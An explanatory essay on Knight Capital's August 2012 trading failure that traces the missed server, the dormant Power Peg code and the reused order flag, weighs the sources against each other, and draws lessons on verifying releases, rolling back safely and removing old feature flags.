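# Knight Capital's 2012 trading failure as a lesson in releasing software

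## What happened at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital Group was a trading firm based in Jersey City, New Jersey. On the morning of 1 August 2012, after a faulty release of new software, its computers sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. Knight needed about 45 minutes to stop them and lost more than $460 million. A group of investors rescued the firm within a week, and it merged with another trading company the following year. Software engineers have retold the story ever since, usually to make a point about how to release software.

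Most retellings rely on *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a settled order issued on 16 October 2013 by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock market. The order sets out the findings of the SEC's investigation and is the source for the technical sequence of events. Most of what the public knows about the money comes from Knight's own statements and press reports of the time.

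### Knight's business and the new NYSE programme

Orders that small investors placed with retail brokers such as TD Ameritrade often went to Knight instead of to a stock exchange. Knight paid the brokers for these orders and guaranteed the investors a slightly better price than the exchange would have given, according to Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012). Knight then used algorithms to look for ways to profit from the orders. It accounted for roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012, counting trades for itself and for customers.

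The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) wanted some of that trade back. Its Retail Liquidity Program (RLP), which the SEC approved as a one-year pilot on 3 July 2012, allowed trading firms to post hidden offers at prices a little better than the best public ones. Only orders from retail investors could trade against these offers. The programme was to start on 1 August. The programme competed with Knight, but Knight wanted its customers to be able to use it.

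That required new code, because the exchange would recognise a retail order only by new values in the electronic message. NYSE's *Technical Changes in Support of Retail Order Program* (2012), a notice to member firms dated 17 July, listed three new order types, each with its own code. An order marked RTO could trade only against the hidden retail offers. One marked RTNR could also trade against other orders at the exchange, and one marked RTR could go on to other markets as well. The notice went out fifteen days before the program started, though the technical specifications it cites date from January.

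Much of Knight's new code had to go into SMARS, the automated router that sent customers' orders to the exchanges. Other Knight systems passed SMARS an order, called the parent order. SMARS checked where shares were available and sent out one or more smaller orders, called child orders, to fill it. A customer's order for several thousand shares might therefore reach the market as a series of child orders, and SMARS had to stop sending them once the parent order was filled.

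### How Power Peg lost its stopping rule

SMARS contained an old function called Power Peg, whose original purpose later writers describe in different ways. An order flag is a marker inside an order that tells the receiving program how to treat it. When one particular flag read "yes", Power Peg took over the order. As the market filled the child orders, separate code added up the shares. Once the total reached the size of the parent order, Power Peg stopped sending child orders.

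Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers that ran SMARS. It was now dead code, which nobody intended to use, but it could still run if an order arrived with the flag set. In 2005 Knight moved the share-counting function earlier in SMARS's sequence of steps so that another application could use it. This disabled the count within Power Peg, and nobody noticed because Knight did not retest Power Peg after the move.

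The SEC order contains no program code, but the logic is simple. If a parent order is for Q shares and F have been filled so far, the rule is to send another child order as long as F is less than Q.

When the market fills a parent order for 1,000 shares in lots of 100, the total filled rises by 100 with each child order. After the tenth, the total equals the size of the parent order, and Power Peg stops.

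Without the count, F stays at zero however many child orders fill. The tenth fill gives the customer all 1,000 shares, but because F is still zero, the system keeps sending child orders, and nothing in the rule can stop it. By the twentieth fill, Knight has bought 2,000 shares and owns the extra 1,000 itself.

### The release and the morning of 1 August

For the RLP, Knight wrote new SMARS code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's old flag to activate it. The same release was meant to delete Power Peg, so setting the flag to "yes" would run only the new code. But on any server that had not received the release, "yes" would still run Power Peg.

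SMARS ran on eight servers. According to the SEC, deployment, the work of putting a new version of a program onto the machines that run it, began on 27 July and continued a few servers at a time on successive days. A technician did not copy the new code to one of the eight. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check, and no one noticed. Accounts differ on how the server was missed. *The Knight Capital Disaster*, which its author calls a second- or third-hand account, attributes the omission to a script that failed silently. The date of the installation is also reported differently. Knight's quarterly filing of 9 August 2012, reproduced in part in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems After August 1* (2012), refers to "the installation that day of trading software", meaning 1 August. The SEC's dates deserve more trust because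 they are more specific and came out of a long investigation.

On 1 August brokers began sending Knight orders eligible for the RLP, with the flag set. Before the market opened, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 e-mails that pointed to the error, but nobody acted on them. When trading began at 9:30, seven servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and sent child orders continuously, regardless of how many shares Knight had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's order-handling system registered that the parent orders were full, but that information never reached SMARS. Knight also had no automatic limit to stop the router.

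Knight's technology staff searched for the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempted fix, they uninstalled the new RLP code from the seven servers that had it. Such a rollback, or return to a program's previous version, is a natural response to a bad release, since the previous version was presumably working the day before. But Knight's previous version contained Power Peg, and orders kept arriving with the flag set, so these seven servers began running Power Peg as the eighth had been. The SEC does not say when the rollback happened or how many orders it affected, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the loss it caused.

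Fortune reported that Knight disabled the faulty software by 10:15. By then 212 parent orders had produced about 4 million executions, or completed trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Each parent order led to an average of about 19,000 executions and 1.9 million shares. The average execution was roughly 100 shares, about the lot size in the worked example, where Power Peg should have stopped after ten executions. The SEC calls the 212 orders "small" without giving their sizes. In its press release, the SEC (2013) refers to 4 million orders instead of 4 million executions, but its order against Knight gives the number of child orders only as "millions".

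### The loss, the rescue and the merger

When the orders stopped, Knight owned about $3.5 billion worth of shares in 80 stocks, a net long position it had never meant to take. It also had a net short position of about $3.15 billion in another 74 stocks, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. NYSE reviewed trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to The Trade.

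Knight's own orders had meanwhile moved prices against it. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than ten per cent while Knight's executions made up more than half of all trading. The firm had pushed many prices up by buying shares, and it appears to have lost the money when it sold them at lower prices, as Popper (2012) explained in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*. Knight could not wait for better prices because, as its chief executive Thomas Joyce later said, it had to sell the position to stay within its capital requirements.

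Published figures for the loss differ. On 2 August Knight Capital (2012) announced that it had traded out of the whole position at a pre-tax loss of "approximately $440 million", and early press reports repeat that number. In its third-quarter results, the company reported trading losses of $457.6 million and professional fees of $3.5 million, a total of $461.1 million. The SEC's figure of "over $460 million" fits this total, although its order describes the figure as a loss on the positions alone. The results do not break down the extra $17.6 million in trading losses, so the first figure may have been a rough estimate.

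Either sum was more than Knight could absorb. Its revenue for the whole second quarter had been $289 million. Its shares fell 32 per cent on Wednesday, the day of the failure, and another 63 per cent on Thursday, to about a quarter of their earlier price. Customers and trading partners began to lose confidence, and Knight depended on short-term funding that could have disappeared overnight.

On Monday 6 August, six firms invested $400 million in Knight. They were Blackstone, GETCO, Stephens, Stifel, TD Ameritrade and Jefferies, which designed the deal (Knight Capital, 2012). They received preferred shares convertible into about 267 million ordinary shares at $1.50 each, or some 73 per cent of the company. A sale on that scale would normally have needed a shareholder vote, but Knight used an exception in the NYSE's rules. In a notice to shareholders, it said its audit committee had found waiting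 for a vote "would seriously jeopardize the financial viability of Knight" (Knight Capital, 2012).

Knight came close to failing, and its existing owners lost most of the company, but it did not go bankrupt. McCrank reported for Reuters in *Knight Capital posts $389.9 million loss on trading glitch* that the firm took on the new investors "to avoid bankruptcy". Later accounts are often less clear. *The Knight Capital Disaster* says the glitch "literally" bankrupted the company, and Willis (2024), a writer on software operations, says Knight went bust after 45 minutes, though both go on to describe the rescue. Knight resumed normal business that same Monday. In December 2012 it agreed to merge with GETCO, one of its rescuers. The combined company, KCG Holdings, announced on 1 July 2013 that the merger was complete (*Knight Capital Group And GETCO Complete Merger*, 2013).

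It is less clear how far the loss breached the capital rules for brokers. Knight said in its August filing that its brokerage subsidiaries had met their net capital requirements "at all times", but the SEC order lists "significant net capital problems" among the consequences of the failure, without elaborating.

### The legal status of the SEC order

The SEC order is a settlement, so no court tested the facts. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, accept a formal censure and hire an independent consultant to review its controls, "without admitting or denying the findings" except on the SEC's jurisdiction over the firm. But Knight's own account agrees with the SEC's on the central point. McCrank's *Knight hires IBM to review August trading glitch* reports that Joyce told an investors' conference in September 2012, more than a year before the settlement, that old software which should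 have been dormant had gone live and flooded the exchange with orders.

The SEC wrote the order to establish that Knight had broken particular rules. The main one was the market access rule of 2010, which requires brokers with direct access to the markets to keep controls "reasonably designed" to limit the risks. This was the SEC's first case under that rule. Because of its purpose, the order describes missing procedures and limits in detail but says almost nothing about what the engineers knew, what pressures they worked under or why Knight left Power Peg in place. Judging Knight by a 2010 rule is also awkward, because jrvarma.in's *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* ranks the decisions of 2003 and 2005 as worse failures than the missed server, and both came years before the rule existed.

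Engineers usually learn from a failure through a post-mortem, a written account by the team involved of what happened and how to prevent a repeat. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) argued that the SEC order cannot serve as one, because it compares Knight's conduct with the rules and leaves out the view of the people closest to the work. The essay also pointed out that electronic trading, unlike aviation, has no independent accident investigator.

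Knight commissioned work that might have filled the gap. It began an internal review in August 2012, and later that month IBM began examining how Knight developed its products, with a report due to the board in the autumn. The consultant appointed under the settlement had to report to Knight and the SEC's staff. None of these reports appears to have been made public. A shareholders' lawsuit could have brought internal documents and testimony into open court, but it ended in a $13 million settlement, which a judge preliminarily approved in March 2015 (Lipkin, 2015, *KCG Pays $13M To End Investors' Suit Over $460M 'Glitch'*).

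## The "Knightmare" essay and the case for automated, verified releases

Engineers began to draw lessons from Knight's failure before anyone outside the firm knew its cause. In August 2012, TechWell's *What Knight Capital Group Needs to Know about DevOps* recommended automating the whole path from building a program to installing it. DevOps is a movement to join software development with day-to-day operations, which many companies leave to separate teams. Its supporters recommended this automation to everyone. The advice could not have come from the facts of the case, since the author admitted that it might take some time to sort out what had happened at Knight.

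The most influential retelling is probably Doug Seven's *Knightmare*, which he posted on his blog in April 2014 after people asked him to write the story down. He had told it in a 2013 conference talk to promote DevOps and continuous delivery, the practice of making releases routine, repeatable and largely automated. He said he had played no part in the events and was relying on what he had read, which by then included the SEC order.

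People still cite the essay. On 17 February 2026 PagerDuty, a company that sells software for responding to outages, devoted an episode of its podcast Page It to the Limit to Knight. PagerDuty's reading list has five sources on the failure, with Seven's essay first and the SEC order last.

### The argument for automation

Seven writes that when a release depends on someone following instructions, the mistake can be in the instructions, in how the person interprets them, or in how they carry them out. He does not put all the blame on whoever installed the software at Knight, because the firm's process did not suit the risk it was taking.

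Even a careful technician is likely to miss a server eventually, because releases repeat the same small step so many times. If a technician forgets a server once in every thousand copies, about 0.8 per cent of releases to eight servers will miss at least one. Over a hundred releases, the chance of missing a server at least once is 55 per cent. The error rate is invented, but with any rate above zero the risk climbs towards certainty as releases accumulate.

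Seven wants firms to automate deployment, configuration (the settings a program runs with) and testing, because a tired technician can lose concentration by the eighth server or repeat a mistake that colleagues thought they had dealt with. When engineers find a mistake in a program, they can correct it once for every later release. Seven concludes that Knight would have avoided the error if it had automated these steps.

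### Where the essay departs from the SEC order

Some of Seven's mistakes exaggerate the stakes without affecting the argument. He writes that a company with "nearly $400 million in assets" went bankrupt in 45 minutes. The figure seems to come from Knight's $365 million in cash and equivalents, but cash is only part of a company's assets, and the rescue kept Knight out of bankruptcy. Knight said on 2 August, as Popper reported, that the loss had "severely impacted" its capital.

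Seven also writes that Knight's executions made up more than half of trading volume during the 45 minutes, as if this were true of the whole market. The SEC gives that share for only 37 stocks, and a share of more than 20 per cent for a wider group of 75. It gives no figure for the whole market.

The "Knightmare" essay's claim that Knight had thoroughly tested the new code is less well supported. The SEC does not say this. It found that the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly, which shows that the new code worked but not how thoroughly Knight had tested it.

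Seven's most important error is writing that Knight "manually deployed" the software, because his whole recommendation depends on the word "manually". The SEC says only that a technician "did not copy the new code" to one server. That could equally describe someone copying files by hand or someone running a program that missed a server.

Willis (2023), in *Knight Capital*, draws the same inference from the same sentence, though he concedes that his analysis is counterfactual because so little else is public. He wants automated tools that leave a signed record of every installation, so that a firm can later show what it did. He was writing for Kosli, which sells software for keeping such records.

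The SEC found that Knight had no written procedures for deploying code to SMARS, although other groups at the firm had them for their own systems. This doesn't fit well with Seven's argument, which is about people who follow instructions badly. Knight's staff may have had no written instructions to follow, and a checklist might have filled that gap just as well as a program.

### The account in which a script did the copying

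*The Knight Capital Disaster* was published on 22 November 2023 by Nima Badizadegan, a computer systems engineer. In his account, Knight had already automated the copying. He drew on public sources and on unnamed people who had worked at Knight at the time.

By his account, Knight's official process was manual. The person doing a release logged in to each SMARS machine, copied the new program across and changed the settings so the machine would run it. The operations team saw that it was easy to miss a machine this way, so they used a script, a short program that went through the machines one after another. One person had written it for convenience, and nobody had tested it or stored it with the firm's other code.

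The script had a bug. If it could not connect to a machine, it carried on to the next one and reported success at the end. When a member of the team ran it on 27 July, one machine was down for maintenance and refused the connection. That machine later came back up with the old version of SMARS, which still contained Power Peg.

Knight then left the new version running for three days before using it for RLP orders, and saw no errors. This could not have revealed the problem, because the outdated machine would behave differently from the others only when an order arrived with the flag set. Badizadegan writes that Knight also tried some RLP orders on a live server, but it chose one that had received the update, so the trial succeeded.

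Parts of this account conflict with the SEC's. Badizadegan counts ten servers, while the SEC counts eight. He says the script updated the machines on a single day, while the SEC describes a release in stages over successive days. He also says the engineers disconnected Power Peg from the flag, while the SEC says they meant to delete it. The SEC is the better source on these points, since Badizadegan was repeating what others had told him.

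But the script itself does not contradict the SEC's account, because a technician who ran a script that skipped a server would have failed to copy the code to it. The SEC was listing missing procedures, so it might well have left out an untested script written by one employee, though former colleagues would probably remember it. The story is plausible, but nobody has publicly confirmed it.

Other retellings mix the two versions. Honeybadger, which sells tools for monitoring software errors, says there were eight servers, as the SEC does, and that the deployment to the eighth "failed silently", as Badizadegan does. It also says Knight shut SMARS down at 9:58, after 28 minutes, while the SEC says the episode lasted about 45 minutes.

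If Badizadegan is right, automation did not prevent the failure and may have helped to hide it, since a technician copying the files by hand would probably have noticed that a machine refused the connection. Seven could fairly reply that he also asks for automated testing, so an untested script is not what he had in mind. But that reply makes his argument depend more on checking that the copies arrived than on copying the files automatically.

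### A check that would have found the missed server

The check is simple. It is meant to show which version of the program every server is running, however the program got there.

1. Engineers list every server that can receive orders. They take the list from the system that distributes the orders, because a list kept inside the release script could omit the same server that the script omits.
2. They compute a fingerprint of the new program, a short string of characters that changes if any part of the program changes.
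3. The checking program asks each server for the fingerprint of the version it is running. Looking at the files on the server's disk is not enough, because a server can hold the new file and still be running the old program.
4. The check passes only if every server replies with the right fingerprint. A wrong answer is a failure, and so is no answer.
5. The check runs again shortly before the new function goes live. Any server that fails gets no orders until someone has fixed it.

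The fourth step makes this different from the script in Badizadegan's account, which reported success because no machine had made it stop. The check reports success only when every machine has confirmed that it has the new version. If a server is down and cannot answer, the check fails, even though the release would pass under the script's rule.

The fifth step covers the days in between. On 27 July someone might reasonably have seen the failure, noted that the machine was down for maintenance and moved on. The machine then came back with the old version. At Knight the second check would have needed to run before about 8 a.m. on 1 August, because SMARS was already processing RLP orders for pre-market trading at 8:01. If that check had failed, Knight could have taken one server offline and started the day with the rest.

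The table compares this check with other safeguards in both versions of the story.

| Safeguard | A technician forgets a server (one reading of the SEC) | A script skips a server that is down (*The Knight Capital Disaster*) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated copying that reports success unless something stops it | Prevents the error | Causes the error |
| Trial of RLP orders on one updated server | Misses it | Misses it |
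| Second person who reads the script's report | Does not apply | Misses it |
| Second person who inspects every server | Finds it | Finds it, if an unreachable server counts as unfinished |
| Version check on the day of release | Finds it | Finds it |
| Version check repeated before launch | Finds it | Finds it, even if staff dismissed the first warning |

The SEC suggested a more modest remedy than Seven's. It said that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" of the deployment could have revealed the missed server and averted the whole event. A second technician could have inspected all eight servers in a few minutes, without automation. In the invented example above, a colleague who catches nine omissions in ten would cut the chance of an undetected one over a hundred releases from 55 per cent to about 8. This holds only if the colleague inspects the servers directly instead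 of trusting the same faulty report as the first technician.

Double-checking by hand becomes less practical as the number of servers grows, and people get careless about checks that almost always pass. These are the best reasons to automate releases, and they apply more strongly to checking the servers than to copying the code onto them.

### Objections from Seven's readers

Some readers who commented on Seven's essay had seen this problem years before Badizadegan wrote. One, dwntwn1973, had worked in the field for nearly twenty years, more than half of them in finance. This reader thought automated deployment "might" have helped Knight, but said automation is only as good as the knowledge of the people who set it up. The reader thought automation was best used for validation, which is tedious to do by hand and therefore easy to skimp on, but doubted that even automated validation would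 have caught Knight's problem if its designers did not know how the servers differed.

The version check partly resolves that doubt. It would detect any old version by its wrong fingerprint, even if the designers did not know that Power Peg existed. They would still need to know that the server existed, which is why the list in the first step is so important.

A commenter signing as Satan wrote that the same thing could have happened with an automated deployment, and that Knight should have removed Power Peg in one release, verified that it was gone, and only then released the new function. Akshat Gupta also wanted two releases, the first to record whether anything still used the old code and the second to remove it. If Power Peg is removed before the new function is released, the failure can happen only if both releases miss the same server, because the second release would also remove Power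 Peg from any server it reached. Verification between the releases still matters because, although a technician is unlikely to forget the same server twice, a script with an incomplete list would miss it every time.

Vj, another commenter, pointed out that no version check can catch a bug in the new code itself. If every server receives the same faulty code, all the fingerprints still match. Eric Minick replied that Knight would have been fine if the deployment had reached every server. That is true of Knight, but it doesn't address Vj's concern, which was about other companies that might release faulty code.

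### An automated release that spread a fault

Something close to Vj's case happened at Cloudflare on 18 November 2025. Cloudflare carries web traffic for other companies and estimates that roughly 20 per cent of websites use its services. Its Bot Management service relies on a "feature file", which Cloudflare's systems regenerate and send out automatically every few minutes.

That day a change to a database's permissions caused a query to return duplicate rows, and the feature file doubled in size. The file then went out "to all the machines that make up our network", chief executive Matthew Prince wrote in the company's post-mortem (quoted in Krebs on Security, 2025). It exceeded a fixed size limit in the program that handled traffic on those machines, and the program crashed.

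At first the network kept failing and recovering. The system sent out a file every five minutes, some good and some bad, according to Converge Digest's *Cloudflare Traces November 18 Outage to Bot Management Feature File Error*. ilert, which sells incident management software, describes parts of the network switching between good and bad states until the failure became constant.

Cloudflare's distribution was repeatable and automatic, as Seven recommends, which is how the bad file reached so many machines so quickly. Checking the file itself before it went out, for example by comparing its size with the limit, could have helped, as could a trial on a small group of machines first. A version check would have passed any machine with the newest file, so it would not have helped.

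Such a trial works when a change takes effect immediately, as the feature file did. It did not help Knight, which released its code in stages over several days, because the dangerous code did not run until the first flagged order arrived. Knight therefore needed to check that every server had the right version, whereas Cloudflare needed to check the file itself for errors.

The comparison is limited because Cloudflare was distributing data, not a new program. Engineers often treat data and settings as less risky than code. A commenter under Seven's essay, m50d, objected to this habit, arguing that configuration changes should go through the same review and trial release as any other change. A person can hardly review a file that a system regenerates every five minutes, so Cloudflare would have had to automate the review as well.

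### Whether automated delivery goes with fewer failures

A single failure cannot show whether automation makes releases safer overall. The best-known research on the question comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a group that has been part of Google Cloud since 2018. One of its measures is the change fail rate, the share of deployments that need immediate intervention, such as a rollback or an urgent fix.

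DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals. In the foreword, Gene Kim, who worked on the 2013 survey from which DORA grew, recalls its finding that reliability seemed to require smaller and far more frequent deployments. He says teams needed automated builds, testing and deployments, among other practices, to achieve this. DORA sorts the teams in the 2025 survey into seven groups, two of which, with about 40 per cent of respondents, combine fast delivery with few failures. It concludes that the trade-off between speed and stability is a myth.

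This is indirect evidence for Seven's argument. DORA grouped the teams by results such as speed, stability and burnout, not by whether they automated their releases, and respondents were describing their own teams. Well-run teams may also automate more and fail less without the automation causing the drop in failures. A further 15 per cent of respondents belong to a group that DORA calls "stable and methodical", which delivers more slowly but is also highly stable, so teams can be stable without delivering fast.

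Another DORA result supports the case for verification more directly. The survey found that greater use of AI in software development is associated with faster delivery but more instability. Google Cloud (2025) attributes this to the larger number of changes, which causes instability when teams lack controls such as strong automated testing and fast feedback. If that explanation is right, making releases easier without improving the checks makes things worse, as the script may have done at Knight.

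None of these figures measures the size of a failure. DX, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams, gives 4 per cent as an industry benchmark for the change failure rate. At that rate, a team that releases weekly would have about two failures a year, most of them presumably minor. Knight's release would count as one failed change, just as a release that broke a button on a website would. DORA also measures how long teams take to recover from a failed deployment, but Knight's 45 minutes would be quick in most businesses.

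## The case against old code and reused flags

The server that Knight missed was dangerous because it still had a trading function, unused since 2003, that could no longer stop and that an order with a single flag could start. A version check would have caught the server, but it would not have removed the function. Many engineers think the function was the real fault and the incomplete release was only the trigger.

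The regulator's findings partly support this case. The SEC listed among Knight's violations a lack of controls to keep abandoned code on its servers from starting up. Knight also had no written rule requiring engineers to test such code after using it for another purpose. The SEC reported that Knight had reused the flag but did not criticise the reuse, so the advice never to reuse a flag comes from later writers.

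The loss also depended on a change Knight made to the old code in 2005, when it broke Power Peg's share count by moving it to suit another application. If the count had still worked in 2012, the eighth server would have filled each flagged order by the wrong method and then stopped. Leaving Power Peg completely alone would therefore have been safer than altering part of it. The SEC suggested that Knight should have retested Power Peg after the 2005 change. The case for deleting old code is that it removes the need for such a retest, which people rarely do when they believe nobody uses the code.

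### How Knight became a warning about feature flags

A feature flag, or feature toggle, is a setting that turns part of a program on or off without a new release. In the simplest case, the program runs the new code if the flag is on and the old code if it is off. Teams use these flags to release unfinished work safely or to try a feature on one per cent of users. Both versions stay in the program until someone removes the flag and the unused version.

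In the widely read guide *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, Hodgson (2017) compares flags to inventory that costs money to hold. He cites Knight as a cautionary tale about managing flags badly, "amongst other things". He thinks a flag that hides unfinished work should generally last no more than a week or two. Some teams schedule a flag's removal when they create it. Others give it an expiry date, and a few add a "time bomb" that makes a test fail once the date has passed.

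Mahdavi-Hezaveh, Dremann and Williams (2019) open *Software Development with Feature Toggles* by writing that the "erroneous repurposing of an old feature toggle" caused Knight to go bankrupt. Knight did not go bankrupt, and the reuse was deliberate. Their opening also leaves out the server that missed the update and the broken count of filled shares, without which the reuse would have done little harm.

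"Software Development with Feature Toggles: Practices Used by Practitioners" reports findings that do not depend on the Knight Capital story. It draws 17 practices from 99 informal sources, such as blog posts and talks, and ten peer-reviewed papers, then adds a survey of practitioners from 38 companies. Cleaning up old flags is one of its four categories of practices. The paper does not call any of the practices "best" because it lacks the evidence.

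### Why an order flag is different

A reader named Krystian, commenting on an article about feature flags by the newsletter writer Anton, objected that Knight's flag was not a feature flag but an order flag. An order flag describes the type of an order, and Krystian argued that the two have little in common beyond the word "flag". Anton conceded the point but thought the story still showed the danger of "latent" code.

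*The Knight Capital Disaster* supports Krystian. By its account, other Knight systems sent orders to SMARS in a compact binary format for speed. Each message had fields for details such as price and size, and one field whose individual bits set options for that order. One of those bits indicated Power Peg. Voss, another writer on the case, also describes a reused bit position. The SEC does not describe the format, but it refers to "orders sent with the repurposed flag", which fits a marker inside the order better than a setting on the server.

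The sender of each order controls its order flag, unlike a feature flag, which the program's operators control. The closest thing to an order flag in Hodgson's guide is a marker in a web request that turns a feature on for that request only. He says an advantage of the marker is that it works whichever server receives the request, but that is true only if every server interprets it the same way.

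The real layout of SMARS's option field is not public, but suppose it had eight bits and the third was originally used to activate Power Peg. A customer wants 1,000 shares, and one of Knight's systems sets the third bit to 1 to mark the order for the RLP.

| Program on the server | Third bit is 0 | Third bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| New version | Ordinary order | RLP order |
| Old version | Ordinary order | Power Peg, with no working stopping rule |

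The message is the same in both rows, and the sender has done nothing wrong. Nobody could find the fault by inspecting the order, because its meaning depends on which server receives it.

This also made the problem harder to switch off. Staff could have turned off a feature flag by changing one setting, but an order flag arrives inside each order, so SMARS had no such setting. Knight could perhaps have told the sending systems to stop marking orders, but Badizadegan writes that staff let the RLP continue that morning because they suspected the newer trading algorithms. Even clearing the bit would probably not have been enough, because Power Peg had no way to finish the parent orders it had already accepted. Someone still had to stop the program.

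Dolfing (2019), who writes case studies of failed projects, argues that a new feature should get a new flag and that reusing the old one had "no substantial benefit". If Knight had used the fourth bit for the RLP, the third would have stayed at 0 and Power Peg would not have started. Depending on how the old program handled bits it did not recognise, the old server might have rejected the order or treated it as an ordinary one. If it had treated the order as ordinary, the customer would have missed a slightly better price.

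But Badizadegan says the field had no spare bits left. If so, reusing the flag let Knight keep the field the same length. In a message with a fixed layout, lengthening one field moves everything after it, so Knight would have had to change every program that sent or read these messages. A server missed by that release could have misread whole orders. Knight could have avoided the choice by removing Power Peg earlier, which would have freed its bit.

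### Why a complete release would still have left a trap

Suppose the technician had updated all eight servers. RLP orders would have gone through correctly on 1 August. If staff had then found an unrelated fault in the new release two days later, they would have returned every server to the previous version. Brokers would still have been sending retail orders and Knight's systems would still have been setting the third bit, so all eight servers would have run Power Peg.

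The old program must never receive a marked order. A complete release ensures this by removing the old program from every server, but a rollback restores it. On 1 August, Knight's staff rolled back seven servers while they were still looking for the source of the problem. A version check would not have warned them, because those servers were then running the version staff had chosen.

To roll back safely, staff would have had to stop marking orders and confirm that no marked orders were still on their way before changing the program. Anyone who did not know the bit's history had no reason to take such care. This danger would have lasted until the next release, after which the previous version would no longer contain Power Peg.

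A safer order of work removes the old meaning before it introduces the new one:

1. Engineers confirm that no system still sets the bit, and have SMARS record any order that arrives with it.
2. They release a version of SMARS that does not contain Power Peg and rejects any order with the bit set.
3. They verify that every server is running this version, including any that were down during the release.
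4. They keep it running until they trust it enough to return to it in an emergency.
5. They release the RLP code, verify every server again, and only then let other systems start setting the bit.

Readers of Seven's *Knightmare* essay suggested separate releases as protection against a missed server. Separate releases also make rollback safe. If the RLP code failed, staff could go back to a version that rejects marked orders. Customers would have to send those orders elsewhere, but Knight would not buy shares without limit.

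Knight might have struggled to fit two releases into July 2012, since the exchange's final notice came only fifteen days before the programme began. But the first four steps had nothing to do with the RLP, and Knight could have taken them at any time in the previous nine years. Even after those steps, a new bit would be better than a reused one if the format had room, because the third bit would still have its old meaning in old logs and documents.

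### Why Power Peg stayed on the servers

In Badizadegan's account, Knight did most of what a careful team does to retire an option. In 2003 it marked the flag as obsolete, moved users to other order types and changed the sending programs so they would not use it by default. It never took the last step of removing the code from SMARS. Engineers had written SMARS somewhat hastily, and parts of Power Peg were intertwined with code that the router still needed.

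Two years later, according to Badizadegan, a reorganisation of the code caused Power Peg's tests to fail, and engineers deleted them because nobody was supposed to be using the function. No public document confirms this part of his account. The SEC says only that Knight inadvertently disabled the count when moving it and did not retest Power Peg. In both accounts Power Peg went untested after 2005, but in Badizadegan's the failed tests had given Knight a warning.

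Leaving the code in place was arguably reasonable, because SMARS handled about one per cent or more of all trading in US-listed shares, and removing tangled code from it could have caused another failure. But deleting the tests while leaving the code able to run made little sense. It would have been simpler to leave the tangled parts alone and make SMARS reject any order with the Power Peg bit set, which would probably have taken only a few lines of code.

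### What Power Peg was for

Badizadegan describes Power Peg as an order type for market makers, traders who offer to buy and sell a share throughout the day. A trader opened an order at a chosen price, and SMARS placed it again at the same price each time the market filled it. The order ended when the trader cancelled it or the total filled reached a very large number.

Other writers say Power Peg was a test program. Dolfing writes that it bought high and sold low to move prices, so Knight could see how its other algorithms behaved in a controlled environment. Statsig, which sells feature-flag software, gives nearly the same account. SmartBear's *The Worst Computer Bugs in History* adds that the program bought at the price sellers were asking and immediately sold at the lower price buyers were offering. Dolfing lists the SEC order as his only source, but the SEC does not call Power Peg a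 test program.

The idea probably came from the market-data firm Nanex, which guessed within a week of the failure that Knight had accidentally released the software it used to test its market-making programs. Tsai (2012), in *Accidental Deployment*, quoted the theory on 7 August, and Durden, of the financial site ZeroHedge, republished it in full. Nanex called the program "the Tester" and wrote that it "indiscriminately buys at the ask and sells at the bid". Nanex did not mention Power Peg, whose role was not yet public.

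Better information came later that month, when the press reported that an old system had gone live by accident, as summarised in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software*. After the SEC published the name Power Peg in 2013, writers seem to have attached Nanex's description to it. The wording and dates suggest this, though none of these writers gives a source for the description.

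The SEC's findings fit the description of Power Peg as an order type better than as a program that kept buying and selling the same stock. The SEC says Power Peg filled parent orders and stopped when they were complete. Knight also ended the morning with positions in all 154 stocks, having bought too much of 80 and sold too much of 74. A program that kept buying and selling the same stock would have lost a little on each pair of trades but ended up holding few shares. Knight's positions came to $6.65 billion after trades in 397 million shares. If nine-tenths of those trades had cancelled out, the remaining shares would have had to average more than $160 each.

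If Power Peg was a test program, Knight should have kept it off its live servers from the start. If it was an order type, it belonged there and became dangerous only after Knight had stopped using it, because of a change made for another purpose. The second case would be a better argument for removing old code, because it would show that a function used safely for years can become unsafe once people stop maintaining it.

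### How far the lesson applies to feature flags

A feature flag can also have two meanings. Many companies keep flag settings in a central service, separate from the program. If a team reuses an old flag's name and one server still has the old program, turning the flag on starts the old function there. If the team rolls back the program but leaves the setting on, every server starts the old function. Hodgson recommends storing settings alongside the code where possible, so that a rollback normally restores the old settings too.

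Teams have less excuse for reusing a feature flag than a bit, because they can always create a new name. Statsig says flags are "cheap to create, never reuse them". It has a commercial interest in customers creating more flags, but the advice is sound. A feature flag is also easier to turn off in an emergency, if staff know which one to change.

Most advice about feature flags is about removing them, but teams often put this off. Tërnava (2026), in *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems*, examined the histories of Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines, and GitLab, a platform for software developers. The median flag lasted 734 days in Kubernetes and 185 in GitLab, counting both removed flags and those still in place. In an average month, Kubernetes developers added about 35 per cent more flags than they removed, and GitLab developers added about 13 per cent more.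 Eight flags still in Kubernetes and 25 still in GitLab had already lasted longer than any flag their project had removed.

A flag that stays in the code for a long time has not necessarily been neglected. Kubernetes tests new features in several stages and releases new versions less often than GitLab. The median flag lasted about six releases in both projects. Tërnava also studied only two projects, both of which publish their code, and in both the flags are meant to be temporary.

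In May 2026, the food-delivery company DoorDash counted 1,659 stale flags, about three per cent of its more than 56,000. It counts a flag as stale if nobody has changed it for 90 days and the code still refers to it, unless the company has retired or exempted it. DoorDash estimates that an engineer needs one to two hours to remove a stale flag by hand, so clearing the backlog would take about 1,700 to 3,300 hours.

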